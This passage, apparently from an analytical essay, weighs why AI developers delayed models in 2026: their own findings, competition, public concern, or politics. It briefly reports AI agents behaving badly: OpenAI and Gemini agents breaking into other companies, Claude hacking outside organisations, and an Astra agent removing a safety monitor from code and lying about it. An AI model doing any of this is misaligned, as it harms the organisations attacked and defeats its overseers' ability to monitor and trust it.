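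No single cause explains all four episodes. The best explanation is that developers often decided when to slow down based on what they had learned about their own models, while competition limited how long they were willing to wait. Outside concern probably mattered most in 2023, when it encouraged companies to write rules that later constrained them. This reading is tentative because four episodes are too few to separate five possible causes. The episodes also include both promises and actions. Anthropic could have dropped a promise in February and delayed a model in November for the same reason, if it wanted to judge each case for itself.

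### Comparing companies in the same months

All the developers faced the same polls and the same administration during the last episode, so comparing them removes some of the confusion. OpenAI, whose agents carried out the largest break-in, paused first and did the most, while Google continued to release models. This suggests that a company's own experience influences its decisions more than public opinion does.

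But outside pressure varied by company. OpenAI also attracted the most hostile attention, including California's lawsuit. Google had a smaller incident of its own but did not announce a comparable pause. Its leaders may have judged that better security would solve the problem, or the company may have tightened its internal practice without publicising it.

The reason for Anthropic's delay is even harder to determine. Amodei wrote that the training delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents" or to a credible concern that one had occurred. The denial deserves some weight, because Anthropic had been a public company for 11 days and a false statement could have led to shareholder lawsuits. It rules out a new, undisclosed incident, but it doesn't mean the summer's incidents were irrelevant, since in September Amodei had named the Hugging Face break-in as one of his two reasons for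 slowing down.

### Too many causes at once

By late November, almost everything that might make a developer more cautious had changed within a few months. Besides the incidents and investigations, Anthropic had told investors that it had crossed its own threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture that gives its author's own views, says that AI systems had found critical flaws in some of the internet's core infrastructure, and that some people called the wave of disclosures "Black October". In October, OpenAI had disclosed another lapse, in which an Astra agent removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it. Democrats had won both chambers of Congress.

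Each change suggests a different reason for the November delay. If the threshold prompted it, Anthropic may have been responding to its models' growing role in research. The disclosures would have made stolen model weights more worrying, since a thief could use a model to find more such flaws. Protecting the weights was one of the delay's two main purposes. If the election prompted the delay, Anthropic may have wanted to influence a Congress more favourable to regulation. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post noticed that the six weeks would end at about the time the new Congress met, and suspected a political gesture.

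The order of events rules out few explanations for the delay. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January, so it presumably made the decision in November at the latest, but Amodei said only that the decision was recent. If the company decided in October, the election result can't have been the cause, though polls could already have suggested who would win. Anthropic announced the delay after its shares had begun trading, which avoided giving investors a new reason for doubt before the sale. That may explain the timing of the announcement, but not the decision.

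### Whether developers' warnings raised concern

Premise 2 is that public concern affects what developers do, but developers may also affect public concern. They know more than anyone else about their models, and their leaders often warn the public. If a developer finds something alarming, it may both delay a model and publish a warning. The public then becomes more worried at about the same time as the developer becomes more careful, and an observer could easily conclude that public pressure forced the delay.

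The warnings came before some of the official attention. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that AI could cause casualties "in the millions or more" and named AI companies as a danger, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He returned to the subject in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing political institutions to the slow-moving trees in *The Lord of the Rings*. In September, senators began negotiating a safety bill, largely because of Jacob Coxon's warning on leaving Anthropic. That warning also came from inside the industry, though it was not part of a company strategy, since Coxon was criticising his former employer.

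There is less evidence that the warnings changed the general public's views. Most people in September's Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown, yet the share who thought AI was harming society had barely risen since August. People may have discounted the warnings because they came from companies that sell AI, or the warnings may have confirmed what people already believed.

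In 2023, the warnings and the rise in concern overlapped more closely. Altman and his colleagues wrote about superintelligence, and other leading figures signed the statement on extinction, in the same months that Pew recorded its 14-point jump. ChatGPT was also spreading then, with heavy press coverage, so Pew's surveys can't show how much of the jump was due to the warnings.

Influence in both directions is also possible. Amodei's warnings could persuade officials to threaten regulation, and that threat could give Google a reason to be more careful. Premise 2 would then be true, even though the concern came partly from a developer.

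### Evidence that would separate the causes

Internal records dated before the public announcement would be the most direct evidence. A memo proposing the November delay because of weaknesses in Anthropic's security would support the company's account, while one discussing the new Congress would support the political explanation. The Federal Trade Commission has demanded documents about security incidents from Anthropic and OpenAI, and embedded evaluators may see other records, but neither the commission nor the evaluators have to publish what they find.

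Incidents that a developer knew about before the public did would be a cleaner test. Gemini broke into the three companies in May, and Google disclosed this in September. If Google discovered the break-ins early and tightened its practices at once, it was responding to its own evidence, because almost nobody outside the company knew enough to be worried. If it changed nothing until *The Wall Street Journal* contacted it, exposure probably mattered more. The same comparison would work for Claude's hacks of other organisations if Anthropic published the date its staff first noticed each case.

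January 2027 will provide another test of Anthropic's stated reason for the delay. The company says it will extend the delay if its security and alignment have not improved enough. Resuming on time would fit that reason if outside evaluators agree that its safeguards are ready. Resuming with weak safeguards would suggest that competition or publicity had mattered more. An extension after public attention had faded would be the strongest evidence that the company was acting on what it knew about its models. Attention may not have faded by then, though, because a new Congress arrives that month.

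A survey experiment could test whether developers' warnings raise concern. Researchers could randomly assign a few thousand people to read a plain account of the Hugging Face break-in, the same account followed by Amodei's warning, or something unrelated. Comparing how worried the first two groups were would show the effect of the warning. Repeating the questions a month later would show whether the effect had lasted long enough to influence a vote or a regulator.
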